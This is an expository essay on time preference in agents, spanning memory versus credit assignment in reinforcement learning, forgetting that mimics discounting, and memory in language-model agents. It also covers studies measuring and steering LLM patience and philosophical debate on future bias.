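An agent can fail at a long task because it has forgotten an early observation, or because training never connected an early action with the reward it produced. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines a separate measure for each limit.

The memory length of a policy is the smallest n such that its actions depend only on the last n observations and actions. The credit-assignment length of a choice is the number of steps until the total reward after the best action first exceeds the total after any worse action. For a task, it is the longest such delay that an optimal policy encounters. If the only reward comes at the last of T steps, the credit-assignment length is T.

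Ni and colleagues built two mazes to separate these lengths. In the passive maze, the agent starts at a sign that shows which way to turn at the far end of a corridor. It must remember the sign for the whole walk, but it gets a small penalty as soon as it falls behind schedule, so the credit-assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point. Stepping back to read it makes no difference to the reward until the final turn, so both lengths equal the length of the task. In either maze, an agent that reads and remembers the sign earns 1, and an agent that walks straight to the end and guesses earns 0.5 on average.

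Transformer agents solved the passive maze at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. Transformers helped when the delay was around 100 steps, and adding layers helped further, though four were no better than two.

The transformers failed in the active maze even though they could remember a sign for much longer than 250 steps, so memory wasn't the cause. They also reached the junction, so they had explored the corridor. The maze doesn't discount rewards, so discounting doesn't explain why they didn't take one step to get information they would need later, though an observer might mistake this for impatience.

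The way the networks learn probably explains much of the difference. *Memo* (2025), a study of simulated robots, points out that attention, the operation a transformer uses to look back, gives training a direct path from a late error to an early memory. Training has no such path from the final reward in the maze to the step back, so the algorithm has to work out the value of that step by estimating rewards over the whole delay.

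These results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of what networks can do, because Ni and colleagues used small networks and standard algorithms that learned by trial and error, without a model of the environment. But the distinction still matters. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list persistent memory and long-range credit together as one of ten desirable properties of an agent that never stops learning. They know of no published evaluation that shows one agent with all ten.

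Later work also shows that a long memory span isn't enough if the agent can't replace what it remembers. Shchendrigin and colleagues joined several corridors together and gave a new sign in each, which made the old one misleading. When corridor lengths varied at random, LSTM agents completed at least 98% of runs in every setting. A transformer agent completed only about half even with a single short corridor, which is no better than guessing. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that sparse rewards made its training unstable. So the type of network alone doesn't determine how well an agent remembers. In a harder task that required tracking several coloured cubes that sometimes jumped to new places, every agent scored zero.

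Failing to forget can make an agent seem more patient. If it keeps an outdated message, it may go on waiting for a reward that a later message has cancelled.

### A forgotten code

In an invented example, an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or walk 20 steps to a locked door with a reward of 3 behind it. It reads the code for the door before it sets out, and at each step it has a 95% chance of keeping the code in memory. If it loses the code, it gets nothing. Its discount factor is 0.99.

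With perfect memory, waiting is worth 3 × 0.99²⁰, or about 2.45, so the agent should walk to the door. With its actual memory, it still has the code at the door only 36% of the time, and waiting is worth

3 × 0.99²⁰ × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

The agent should take the reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the delayed reward by 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, so the agent chooses exactly as if it had perfect memory and a discount factor of 0.94. Its effective horizon appears to be about 17 steps instead of 100, although its objective hasn't changed.

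The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that might not survive each step. But the risk of not surviving lowers the value of every later reward, while the risk of forgetting the code lowers the value only of rewards that need it. If the door had no lock, the same agent would wait. An observer who fitted a discount factor to its choices would get 0.94 for locked doors and 0.99 for unlocked ones.

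The shape of the apparent discounting depends on how the agent forgets. For instance, an agent that remembers exactly its last ten observations would discount a reward only through γ if it can reach the reward within that window, and would give no weight to a reward just beyond it.

The example also assumes that the agent's choices account for its forgetting. An agent can learn to do this through reinforcement learning, because if it trains with this memory, it will often reach the door without the code. An agent that plans with a model of the world but ignores its own forgetting would value waiting at 2.45 and set out. It would look patient but do worse than if it had taken the reward of 1.

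### Discounting that comes from poor foresight

Poor information about the future can produce a similar appearance. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model an agent that is perfectly patient but can only estimate what a later reward will be worth. It forms a noisy impression of the reward and combines it with what it knows about rewards of that kind. By Bayes' rule, its best estimate is

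μ + D(t) × (impression − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance).

Here μ is the average value of such rewards, the prior variance measures how much they vary, and t is the delay. The noisier the impression, the more the agent relies on the average. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay, D(t) becomes 1/(1+αt), which is hyperbolic discounting. The constant α is the noise variance for one period divided by the prior variance.

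Suppose α is 0.1 and the average μ is zero. A reward worth 3 then seems to be worth 1.5, on average, when it is ten periods away. The agent's estimate becomes more accurate as the reward gets closer, so it may change its mind. But it has no self-control problem and wouldn't give up any reward to restrict its later choices. A naive hyperbolic agent wouldn't either, so an observer can't tell the two apart by seeing an agent refuse such a restriction.

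Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts different values from discounting when the average reward isn't zero. If the average is 1, a reward worth 0.5 seems to be worth 0.75 when it is ten periods away, because poor foresight moves values towards the average. A discounter would value it at less than 0.5, because discounting shrinks values towards zero.

In a 2015 experiment by Blanchard and Hayden, monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract choice task on a computer, but showed very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. If the monkeys had just cared less about later rewards, the type of task should have made little difference.

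The forgetful agent with the code may not be making a mistake, since it is right that it will probably fail at the door. Gabaix and Laibson's agent has poor foresight, so it underestimates a later reward that it could collect. The first agent therefore needs a better memory, while the second needs better information about the reward.

### What happens to the discounted objective

Limited memory can also leave a designer without a clear definition of the best policy. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studied agents with no memory.

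In one example, two states look the same to the agent. Button A gives a reward of R in one state and −R in the other, and button B does the reverse. The agent moves to the other state only when it presses the button that gives R. If R is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart gets a return of 10. An agent that always presses the same button gets −8 at best, and one that chooses by coin flip gets 0 on average. An agent that remembers only which button it pressed last can alternate between them and get at least 8.

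Singh and colleagues show that, for memoryless agents, there may be no single policy that is best from every observation. They define the value of an observation as the average value of the hidden states that could produce it, weighted by how often the policy leads to each one. Changing the policy can change both these weights and the values of the hidden states.

In an invented example, an agent moves back and forth between a counter and a back room. At the counter, it can borrow 10 and repay 10 in the back room, or deposit 10 and collect 11 there. The back room looks the same whether the agent borrowed or deposited, and it has no choice there. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

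| Policy | Value at the counter | Value in the back room | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always borrow | 5.26 | −5.26 | 0 |
| Always deposit | −0.53 | 10.53 | 0.5 |

Borrowing is better from the counter and depositing is better from the back room, so neither policy is best from both. An agent that remembers what it did at the counter doesn't have this problem, because it distinguishes two back-room states, one with a debt and one with a deposit. Borrowing from now on gives the highest value in both states.

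The designer of a memoryless agent therefore has to decide how much each observation counts. Singh and colleagues, and later Naik and colleagues, argue against counting only the first one. If each observation counts in proportion to how often the agent meets it, γ doesn't affect how policies rank, as the section on the discount factor showed, and depositing ranks higher. Naik and colleagues add that the same is true of other weights on delay, as long as their sum is finite. Hyperbolic weights have an infinite sum, so the result doesn't apply to them.

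The best memoryless policy can be hard to find even when the objective is clear. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, although memoryless policies often do fairly well in practice.

Missing memory can also disrupt credit assignment. In another of Singh and colleagues' examples, two observations are both followed by the same third observation, but only one of them reliably leads on to a reward of 2. A simple algorithm that updates each observation's value from the value of the next gives the first two the same value, because the same observation follows both. The agent then undervalues the delayed reward only because an observation on the way to it is ambiguous.

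### What language-model agents keep

A language model's context window limits how many tokens it can take into account at once. For longer tasks, the model relies on its harness, the software that runs its tools and manages its memory. Chen and colleagues point out that a long task doesn't have to fit in the window, because the harness can shorten the record as it goes. Even a system with a very large window may start every session with nothing from the last one.

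| Form of memory | What it preserves | How information gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The exact text of recent work | Older text drops out at the limit |
| Summary | Whatever seemed important at the time | Details disappear each time the harness condenses the record |
| Memory file | Notes, potentially across many sessions | The agent doesn't write something down, or doesn't look it up |

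The way an agent's memory is limited could affect how patient it appears. As an invented example, suppose a harness summarizes the agent's work every 50 turns, and each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular instruction. If a reward 200 turns away depends on that instruction, four summaries reduce its expected value by about a third. The agent would appear to discount the reward in steps, one for each summary, rather than smoothly with each turn.

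Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating different kinds of persistence as interchangeable. Their examples include conversation context, memory of past episodes, a task record from which work can resume, learned skills, and authority to act. A purchasing agent might keep its access to a company's account after its harness has dropped the instruction to wait for a lower price. It would then buy at once and appear impatient.

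Old records can also mislead an agent. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia et al., 2026) distinguishes a long task, which ends when its one objective is settled, from a long-lived setting, in which users, files and rules persist across many tasks. An agent's records capture only part of such a setting, and they go out of date as it changes. Correcting a saved preference can improve all later reports, though it doesn't change those already finished.

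An agent with limited memory has to learn that taking good notes now will help it later. If a training episode ends with the session, the agent gets no credit for a note that helps only in the next session. It may still write notes because its instructions or training text encourage it to. Otherwise, a short training horizon can lead an agent to neglect its notes as well as favor immediate rewards.

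Some developers train memory directly. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) describes several systems, including MEM1 and MemAgent, that use the reward from a later task to train the model to choose what to store. If the notes were already good, a useless edit can get credit for a good result, so the paper's own method is meant to isolate what each rewrite contributed.

Some evidence suggests that better memory helps agents with long tasks, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other improvements. In *Memo*'s navigation tests with simulated robots, agents that repeatedly passed on a summary did better when the summary was larger, though *Memo*'s own method still had a success rate about 5% higher. For language-model agents, Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. But a harness also handles retries and recovery from errors,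 so memory may account for only part of the gain.

Dou and colleagues note that some agents have worked on a single complex task for tens of hours, but their progress often levels off during these runs. All of this evidence concerns whether agents can finish long tasks. An agent might get better at finishing them without becoming more willing to choose a later reward over an earlier one.

### Telling an impatient agent from a forgetful one

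Changing how much the agent has to remember, while keeping the rewards and delay fixed, would help distinguish limited memory from true discounting. An experiment could compare the agent with the code to an agent that has perfect memory and a true discount factor of 0.94.

| Offer | Impatient agent | Forgetful agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 now, or 3 after 20 steps with the code | Takes the 1 | Takes the 1 |
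| The same, but the door has no lock | Takes the 1 | Waits |
| The same, but the agent carries the code in writing | Takes the 1 | Waits |
| A written copy of the code, for a price paid now | Pays nothing | Pays up to 1.45 |

The written code would not help Gabaix and Laibson's agent, but seeing clearly what is behind the door should make it more patient. An agent that has never learned to make an early investment needs a different test, such as Ni and colleagues' mazes. If an agent succeeds when it starts at the sign but fails when it has to step back to it, its memory is good enough and the problem is credit assignment.

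A trained agent may ignore the written code because it learned to take the 1 where there were no notes and never learned what a note is for, so ignoring the code doesn't prove that the agent is impatient. It would need some practice with notes before the test could be a good measure of its patience.

Language models pose a further problem, because a note about the code also draws the model's attention to the later reward. The experimenter should therefore give some agents a note of the same length that mentions the door and the reward but leaves out the code. If both notes make the model wait equally often, the reminder of the reward probably changed its choice, and the experiment has shown little about its memory.

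## How patient are language models when they are tested?

Researchers test a language model's patience much as psychologists test a person's, by asking it to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They repeat the question with different sums and delays. Suppose a model takes $100 today over $140 in 100 days, but would wait for $160. Its indifference point, the later sum it values as much as $100 today, is then about $150, so a dollar 100 days away is worth about 67 cents to it. Researchers plot the indifference points for several delays as a discount curve, then fit a formula to it to get a single discount rate.

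The usual formula is the hyperbolic one, 1/(1+kt). With the delay t in days, the model in the example has a k of 0.005.

| k per day | Value kept after 30 days | After 100 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 0.005 | 87% | 67% | 35% |
| 0.013 | 72% | 43% | 17% |

### More patient than which people?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and reported that language models discount money 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. The models' discount rates were below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people.

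In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. They asked each model to answer as a survey participant who is paid in tokens, a made-up currency that works in any language. The model had to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years later. The larger number corresponded to a yearly interest rate of between 5% and 200%. The researchers repeated the test in 22 languages.

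GPT-3.5's choices depended on the length of the wait but not on the reward for waiting. It was no more likely to wait three extra years for 27,000 tokens than for 1,157. When both rewards came at the same time, its choices did depend on the amounts, so it could compare them. No discount rate describes this behaviour, because increasing the later sum does not make waiting more likely. GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it still discounted much more steeply than people do.

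The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare the models with different people. The figure of 0.013 comes from the people without a drug problem in a 1999 study of heroin users. At that rate, someone would need about $575 in a year to give up $100 today, which is a yearly interest rate of 475%. Goli and Singh compare the models with people in studies where the yearly rates were all below 100%. For a model with a k one third as large as 0.013, the amount would be about $258, a rate of 158%. That model would be far more patient than the first group and less patient than the second.

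This calculation extends the curve to a full year, but the questionnaire only covers delays of up to about six months, so the yearly figures are rough. Even the "patient" models discount the future more steeply than bank interest rates would imply. At the bottom of the reported range, a k of about 0.0016 corresponds to 59% interest for the first year.

A better way to find out whether newer models are more patient is to ask an old and a new model the same question. *EconEvals* (2025) does this by having the model choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and another sum later. With a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted a smaller later sum than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and it chose more consistently. The test also checks whether the model can choose correctly when the prompt specifies an interest rate. A model that fails this check may look impatient only because it can't do the calculation.

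### What shape is the curve?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at the shape of the discount curve. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a smooth curve to the model's choices to find its indifference point, and then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic formula to these points. GPT-4o's curve was very close to hyperbolic, and the exponential formula fitted it poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbolic formula fitted better and the exponential one fitted worse.

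Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on future value, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the models' discount curves alone. We also need to know how fast they discount. A hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.5 per month gives a reward 60 months away about 3% of its full value, while an exponential discounter with a γ of 0.98 per month gives it about 30%.

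The experiment also does not show that these models' preferences reverse as time passes. Such reversals are the main reason hyperbolic discounting matters for an agent. The experiment always offered the $1,000 immediately, while Goli and Singh always put the sooner reward a month away to keep any special attraction of immediate money out of their results. To test for reversals, a researcher would have to offer the same two sums at both near and distant dates, for example today versus in one month, and in twelve months versus in thirteen.

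Some models' answers are too inconsistent to produce a usable discount curve, and Mazeika and colleagues left these models out of their main analysis. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that this problem is common. It offered models a smaller sum today or roughly $25, $55 or $85 later, and measured how often they waited. A coherent discounter should wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer. Most of the models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before they answer. We could still fit a k to such answers, but we would learn very little from it.

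### Waiting for money that comes too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They wrote 960 investment problems, each offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. The problems that counted toward the result set a deadline one to five years away, after which the outcome no longer mattered. The ten-year option can't pay out by then, so the model should choose the $20,000 however patient it is.

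Qwen3-4B, the small open model the researchers studied most closely, chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. The split was nearly even because the model's answer depended on the order of the options, which the researchers swapped, and not because it found the two equally good. The size of the reward made almost no difference. When the problem had no deadline, however, the model preferred the same option whichever came first.

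The researchers also gave the problems to 29 other models. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, solved 95% to 100% of the problems. The smaller Claude models achieved this by using a simple either-or rule that failed when the deadlines were longer.

This tests competence rather than patience, but it affects how we should read the other results. If a model chooses to wait for money that will arrive years too late, its willingness to wait in an ordinary choice is weak evidence that it values later money.

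### How much the question matters

Simple instructions can change a model's apparent patience. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a smaller amount sooner and 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would choose to wait. The researchers used this number to calculate a discount factor for the delay, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. They then measured how far the discount factor moved when they told the model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented".

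The largest possible shift was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, came close to it. They also waited more when told to act as a finance minister and less when told to imagine a national disaster, but no model adjusted its answers to the country it was supposed to live in. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers to the same question varied.

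The other ten models may have failed because of the format. To answer correctly, a model has to work through eight choices, find the point where it would switch, and report only the number. A model that can't do this without writing down its reasoning will give an arbitrary number, however patient it is. The list also can't distinguish between very patient models, since 0.95 is the highest score available. People usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones, so a rate based on 20 cents isn't directly comparable with one based on $1,000.

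Reasoning before the answer can also change the result, but not in a consistent direction. GPT-4 became more patient when Goli and Singh asked it to explain its decision first, though it remained less patient than people. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The content of the reasoning may matter. Goli and Singh found GPT-4 was more likely to mention risk and uncertainty when the gap between the two payments was longer. If a model's reasoning leads it to treat the later payment as uncertain, it may choose the earlier one even if it doesn't discount for the delay itself.

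The order of the options is another source of error, because language models tend to favour whichever comes first. Goli and Singh therefore presented each order half the time, as did Mazeika and colleagues. This removes the bias from the average, but a model that chooses only by position will then seem indifferent at every delay.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how much a measured preference depends on the question's format. He put 15 outcomes to eight models in five formats, five times each. In one format, the model chose between two situations. In another, he gradually increased the downside of collecting points until the model stopped, and in a third, he asked directly how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

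After separating out random variation between repeats, Hung found that 87.6% of the differences in how models ranked the outcomes depended on the format, and only 12.4% held across formats. In 200 simulations where the format had no effect, the share that depended on format averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model's choices between two situations matched its predictions of those choices almost perfectly, but the choices were almost unrelated to its answers in the numerical version of the format with rising costs (a correlation of 0.01).

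We can't apply the 87.6% figure to time preferences. Hung's outcomes concerned the treatment of AI systems, such as shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Sums of money have an obvious order, which might make answers about them more stable. The figure also covers only five of the eight models, because the other three, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main calculation. It varied a lot between outcomes, and the models' answers about human oversight were fairly reliable across formats.

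But his design would work for time preferences. Researchers could give the same models the same sums and delays as single choices, as a list with a switching point, and as a request to name the smallest acceptable later sum. If the same model was the most patient in every format, it would make sense to talk about that model's patience. None of the studies in this section can show this, because each relies mainly on one format for its discount rates.

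### Changing a model's patience from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's choices without changing the question. A language model processes text in layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B on pairs of answers, one about the near term and one about the long term. For example, one answer was about what a team can deliver in 30 days and the other was about where it wants to be in ten years. They subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. This gave them a direction that they could add to or subtract from the model's activations while it answered new questions.

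None of the training pairs involved a choice between sums of money. Mráz and Shenk then had the model advise a user who could take one sum now or another after a delay of one hour to ten years. For each delay, they estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to recommend waiting.

| Steering | Average multiple needed to wait | Share of answers that favour waiting |
|---|---|---|
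| Strongly towards the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The effect was largest at long delays. When the delay was ten years, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate sum, even when the later one was 100 times larger. When it was steered towards the long term, its threshold for recommending the later sum was less than 1.8 times the immediate one, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 6% a year or lower. Adding a random direction of the same strength had a smaller, inconsistent effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the result.

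It is less clear what the direction represents. Mráz and Shenk point out that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and focused on prevention, while short-term ones are more practical and reactive. Adding the direction might therefore make the model favour whatever sounds strategic. The intervention was also large, roughly a third to two thirds of the usual size of the activations. On a travel-planning test, a moderate push towards the long term helped the model satisfy more common-sense requirements, but the strongest push made its plans worse.

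Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the part of Qwen3-4B that determines its choices between short-term and long-term options. Several methods pointed to the middle and upper layers, especially one component in layer 24 that moves information between positions in the text. The model's activations represent time horizons, from seconds to centuries, in rough order. Where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, this information is reduced to a binary signal favouring either the short-term or the long-term option.

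The layer that best reveals a preference isn't necessarily the best place to change it. The researchers could predict whether an answer was short-term or long-term most accurately from layer 26 (99.2%), but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. The same part of the network also carries unrelated information about how reliable a chain of reasoning is, so it isn't dedicated to patience.

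These experiments are good evidence that something inside the models affects their choices between sooner and later outcomes. They don't show that the models want later outcomes for their own sake. A model that only gives advice must also have an internal state that determines whether it recommends waiting, and researchers could steer that state in the same way.

### Advice, imitation or preference?

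The money in all these tests is hypothetical, and in most of them it wouldn't go to the model anyway. The models are also asked for different things in different tests.

| Study | What the model has to do | Who would get the money |
|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | Answer as a survey participant | The imagined participant |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Pick the state of the world it prefers | Presumably the model |
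| Mazyaki and colleagues | Say when it would start to wait, often in a role | The model or the character it plays |
| *EconEvals* | Choose on behalf of a user | The user |
| Mráz and Shenk | Tell a user what to choose | The user |

If the model is giving advice, its own patience should hardly matter. A user who can borrow and save at 5% a year should wait for $110 in a year instead of taking $100 now, even if the user is impatient, because borrowing against the later sum leaves them better off. Good advice would therefore follow the interest rate, adjusted for the risk that the later payment never comes. A rate of 5% a year equals a k of about 0.00014 a day. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found rates more than ten times higher, so either the models' answers allow for a large risk of non-payment or they don't follow a financial adviser's reasoning.

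Some of the results look more like imitation. Goli and Singh found that both GPT models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, in which people can talk about the future in the present tense. Earlier research found the same pattern among human speakers. A model that has learned from what German speakers write might well become more patient in German, while a model with a single time preference of its own would have no obvious reason to. The hyperbolic curves could have a similar origin, since people tend to discount that way too.

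Role-play makes a model's answers hard to interpret, even when the question is about the model itself. When Mazyaki and colleagues told DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini to act as an AI, both made patient choices. The researchers take this as a sign that the models regard themselves as future-oriented. But the models may just have been playing the role of an AI, as they played the role of a finance minister.

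If a model really had a time preference, we would expect it to affect what the model does as well as how it answers questions. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared the two for other preferences in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They used 15 tests, ten established and five of their own, to measure how much weight three models gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict what the models did in games where these aims conflicted, although behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another.

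They also estimated a discount factor from each model's play, along with a separate probability that the model looks only one step ahead. The two are easy to confuse because a player who doesn't consider the next round may make the same move as one who considers it but doesn't care about it. But the 15 tests involved no delays, so the study doesn't show whether a model's choices between money now and money later predict its discounting in the games. To find out, a researcher could give an agent a long task and let it choose between a little extra computing time now and more later. Unlike the hypothetical $100, the computing time would affect what the agent could achieve.

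### Is there a link to discounting in training?

The discount factor (γ) used in training is a poor explanation for a model's k. As explained in the first section, that factor applies to tokens or turns, and developers commonly set it to 1. If it carried over directly to choices about money, a model trained with γ = 1 would never prefer a smaller sum just because it came sooner.

The text a model learns from before reinforcement learning and the kind of answer developers later reward are more likely sources. Hung's study provides weak evidence that later training matters. Two of his models, Llama 3.1-70B and Hermes 3, started from the same pretrained network, but their rankings of the 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37% of the time, so noise could explain much of the difference.

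None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, trained otherwise identical models with different discount factors and compared their choices between sums of money. This experiment would be fairly easy with the method of Ayoub and colleagues, who discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens. Researchers could train copies of one model with several values of γ and give each copy the same questions about money. They would have to keep the amount of reasoning before each answer the same, because a lower γ teaches the model to reason less, which alone could change its apparent patience.

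A stronger test would use a discount factor that applies to the delays themselves. For example, researchers could train copies of a model to run a simulated shop, with γ applied once per simulated day and varied between copies, so that some learned to invest in stock for next month and others to sell everything at once. They could then test whether the copies that had learned to invest also preferred $150 in 100 days to $100 today. If γ changed how the copies ran the shop but not how they answered, questions about money would be a poor way to detect how training had changed a model's time horizon.

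## Do trained agents value the past differently from the future?

The models in the previous section chose between two future sums. Rios-Sialer and colleagues, for instance, define every option by a reward and a positive delay, which excludes past rewards. But people also show future bias, which means they prefer their pleasures to be in the future and their pains in the past.

### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

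The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* (Greene, Latham and colleagues, 2021) quotes it at length. A patient wakes up in hospital and can't remember going to sleep. He is there for a safe but very painful operation without anaesthetic, after which patients get a drug that erases their memory of the last few hours. The nurse tells him that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, and she goes to find out which.

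Parfit would be greatly relieved to learn that he had the ten-hour operation. He prefers a life with nine more hours of pain because the pain is over. Some philosophers think that people have what Greene and colleagues call absolute future bias, meaning that they give past pains and pleasures no weight. Someone with a weaker bias gives them some weight, but less than future ones.

In an early experiment, Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson (2008) asked people to set fair pay for a session of boring data entry. Greene and colleagues report that participants gave themselves 60% more for future work than for the same work in the past. The timing made no difference when the worker was a stranger.

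Greene and colleagues tested whether the bias survives a ratio of ten to one, as in Parfit's case. Participants imagined being an astronaut halfway through a ten-year voyage who wakes and briefly can't remember the meal schedule. Either the ship has already served a meal ten times, most recently yesterday, or it will serve it once, tomorrow. The meal was either the astronaut's favourite or the one they most disliked. Other participants answered the same questions about an astronaut called Freddie.

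| Meal | Prefer ten in the past | Prefer one tomorrow | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own most disliked | 62.5% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| Own favourite | 65.7% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Freddie's most disliked | 77.1% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Freddie's favourite | 64.9% | 16.2% | 18.9% |

Most people chose the ten past meals in every row. For disliked meals, this shows a strong future bias, because they accepted ten times as many bad meals to have them over with. For favourite meals, it is the opposite of what an absolute future bias predicts. In an earlier experiment with equal numbers of meals, most people wanted the favourite meal to be in the future. So they do have a future bias for good things, but it is too weak to outweigh ten past meals.

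These figures come from 302 of the 522 participants, because the researchers excluded those who failed to answer or failed an attention check. The study used only one unequal ratio, so it doesn't show how many past meals it takes to balance one future meal.

Parfit's amnesia drug matters because people's preferences about past pain depend on whether they will remember it. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between ten painful events in the past and one in the future. Most hoped for the ten past events if they would never remember them, but people had no clear preference if their memories were about to return. Remembering the pain would itself be unpleasant in the future, so people who prefer less past pain may partly be trying to avoid bad memories.

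Shardlow and colleagues also describe a study in which participants gave fewer future-biased answers when they imagined that they could change the past. The study's researchers suggest that people discount past events because they normally can't influence them. This explanation fits reinforcement learning well, since an agent in training has no use for a reward it can no longer affect.

### Is future bias irrational?

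Many philosophers think it is irrational to care less about a pain just because it is further away in time, but rational to care less about it because it is over. Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, call this combination normative hybridism. Its critics, the time-neutralists, argue that if distance in time is no reason to care less about a pain, then the fact that it is over is no reason either.

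The usual reply is that past and future differ in a way that near and far don't. Some defenders of the bias, following Arthur Prior, hold that the past and future differ metaphysically and that relief is a proper response to that difference. Time-neutralists have therefore looked for other signs that the bias is arbitrary. For example, they argued that people have it about their own pains but not about other people's. The answers about Freddie are evidence against this. Greene and colleagues suggest that the difference between good and bad meals could support a new version of the argument, because a metaphysical difference between past and future should apply equally to both kinds of meal.

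A deeper reply is that preferences like these don't need a reason. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, discusses a man who would rather have a painful operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, although Mondays feel no different to him. His preference seems absurd, but it doesn't contradict anything else he wants. On a view associated with David Hume, there are no reasons for basic preferences, so they can be irrational only if they conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs. A bias towards the future would then be no more irrational than the man's dislike of Mondays. Podgorski doesn't settle whether Hume's view is right, and argues that most of the major arguments on both sides have serious weaknesses.

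In 2011, Tom Dougherty avoided the question of reasons by arguing that future bias can make someone worse off for certain. His argument combines the bias with risk aversion, which here means being willing to accept slightly more pain on average in exchange for a smaller gap between the better and worse outcomes. The following version uses invented numbers.

A patient is on one of two courses of treatment, chosen by a fair coin flip, and she doesn't know which. On the early course she has four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. On the late course she has no surgery on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. A drug will make her forget Tuesday.

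1. **Monday.** All the pain lies ahead, so she expects a total of either 5 hours or 3. A doctor offers a pill that will shorten Thursday's operation by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. The totals become 4 hours 30 minutes and 3 hours 31 minutes. The pill adds half a minute on average but halves the gap, so she takes it.
2. **Wednesday.** Tuesday's pain no longer counts for her. She faces either 30 minutes (early course) or 3 hours 31 minutes (late course). The doctor offers a second pill, which will shorten the operation by 30 minutes on the late course and lengthen it by 31 minutes on the early one. This changes the possibilities to 1 hour 1 minute and 3 hours 1 minute. The gap shrinks again, so she takes the second pill too.
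3. **Thursday.** On either course, one pill has removed 30 minutes and the other has added 31. She has one minute more pain than if she had refused both.

A time-neutral patient with the same attitude to risk would refuse the second pill. She would still count Tuesday's four hours on Wednesday, so for her the pill would widen the gap between the totals from 59 minutes to 2 hours.

The future-biased patient takes the first pill even if she knows on Monday that she will take the second. If she refuses the first, her total will be either 5 hours 31 minutes or 2 hours 30 minutes, a gap of more than three hours, while taking both reduces the gap to two hours. To avoid the loss, she would need some way to bind herself on Monday, as the sophisticated hyperbolic agent did by buying a lock.

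The argument needs risk aversion as well as future bias. A patient who cared only about average pain would refuse both pills, because each adds half a minute. A defender of the bias can also say that each of the patient's choices was sensible when she made it, and that a bad overall result doesn't show that any of them was irrational. According to Greene and colleagues, Antti Kauppinen takes the middle position that the bias is permissible as long as the person never acts on it.

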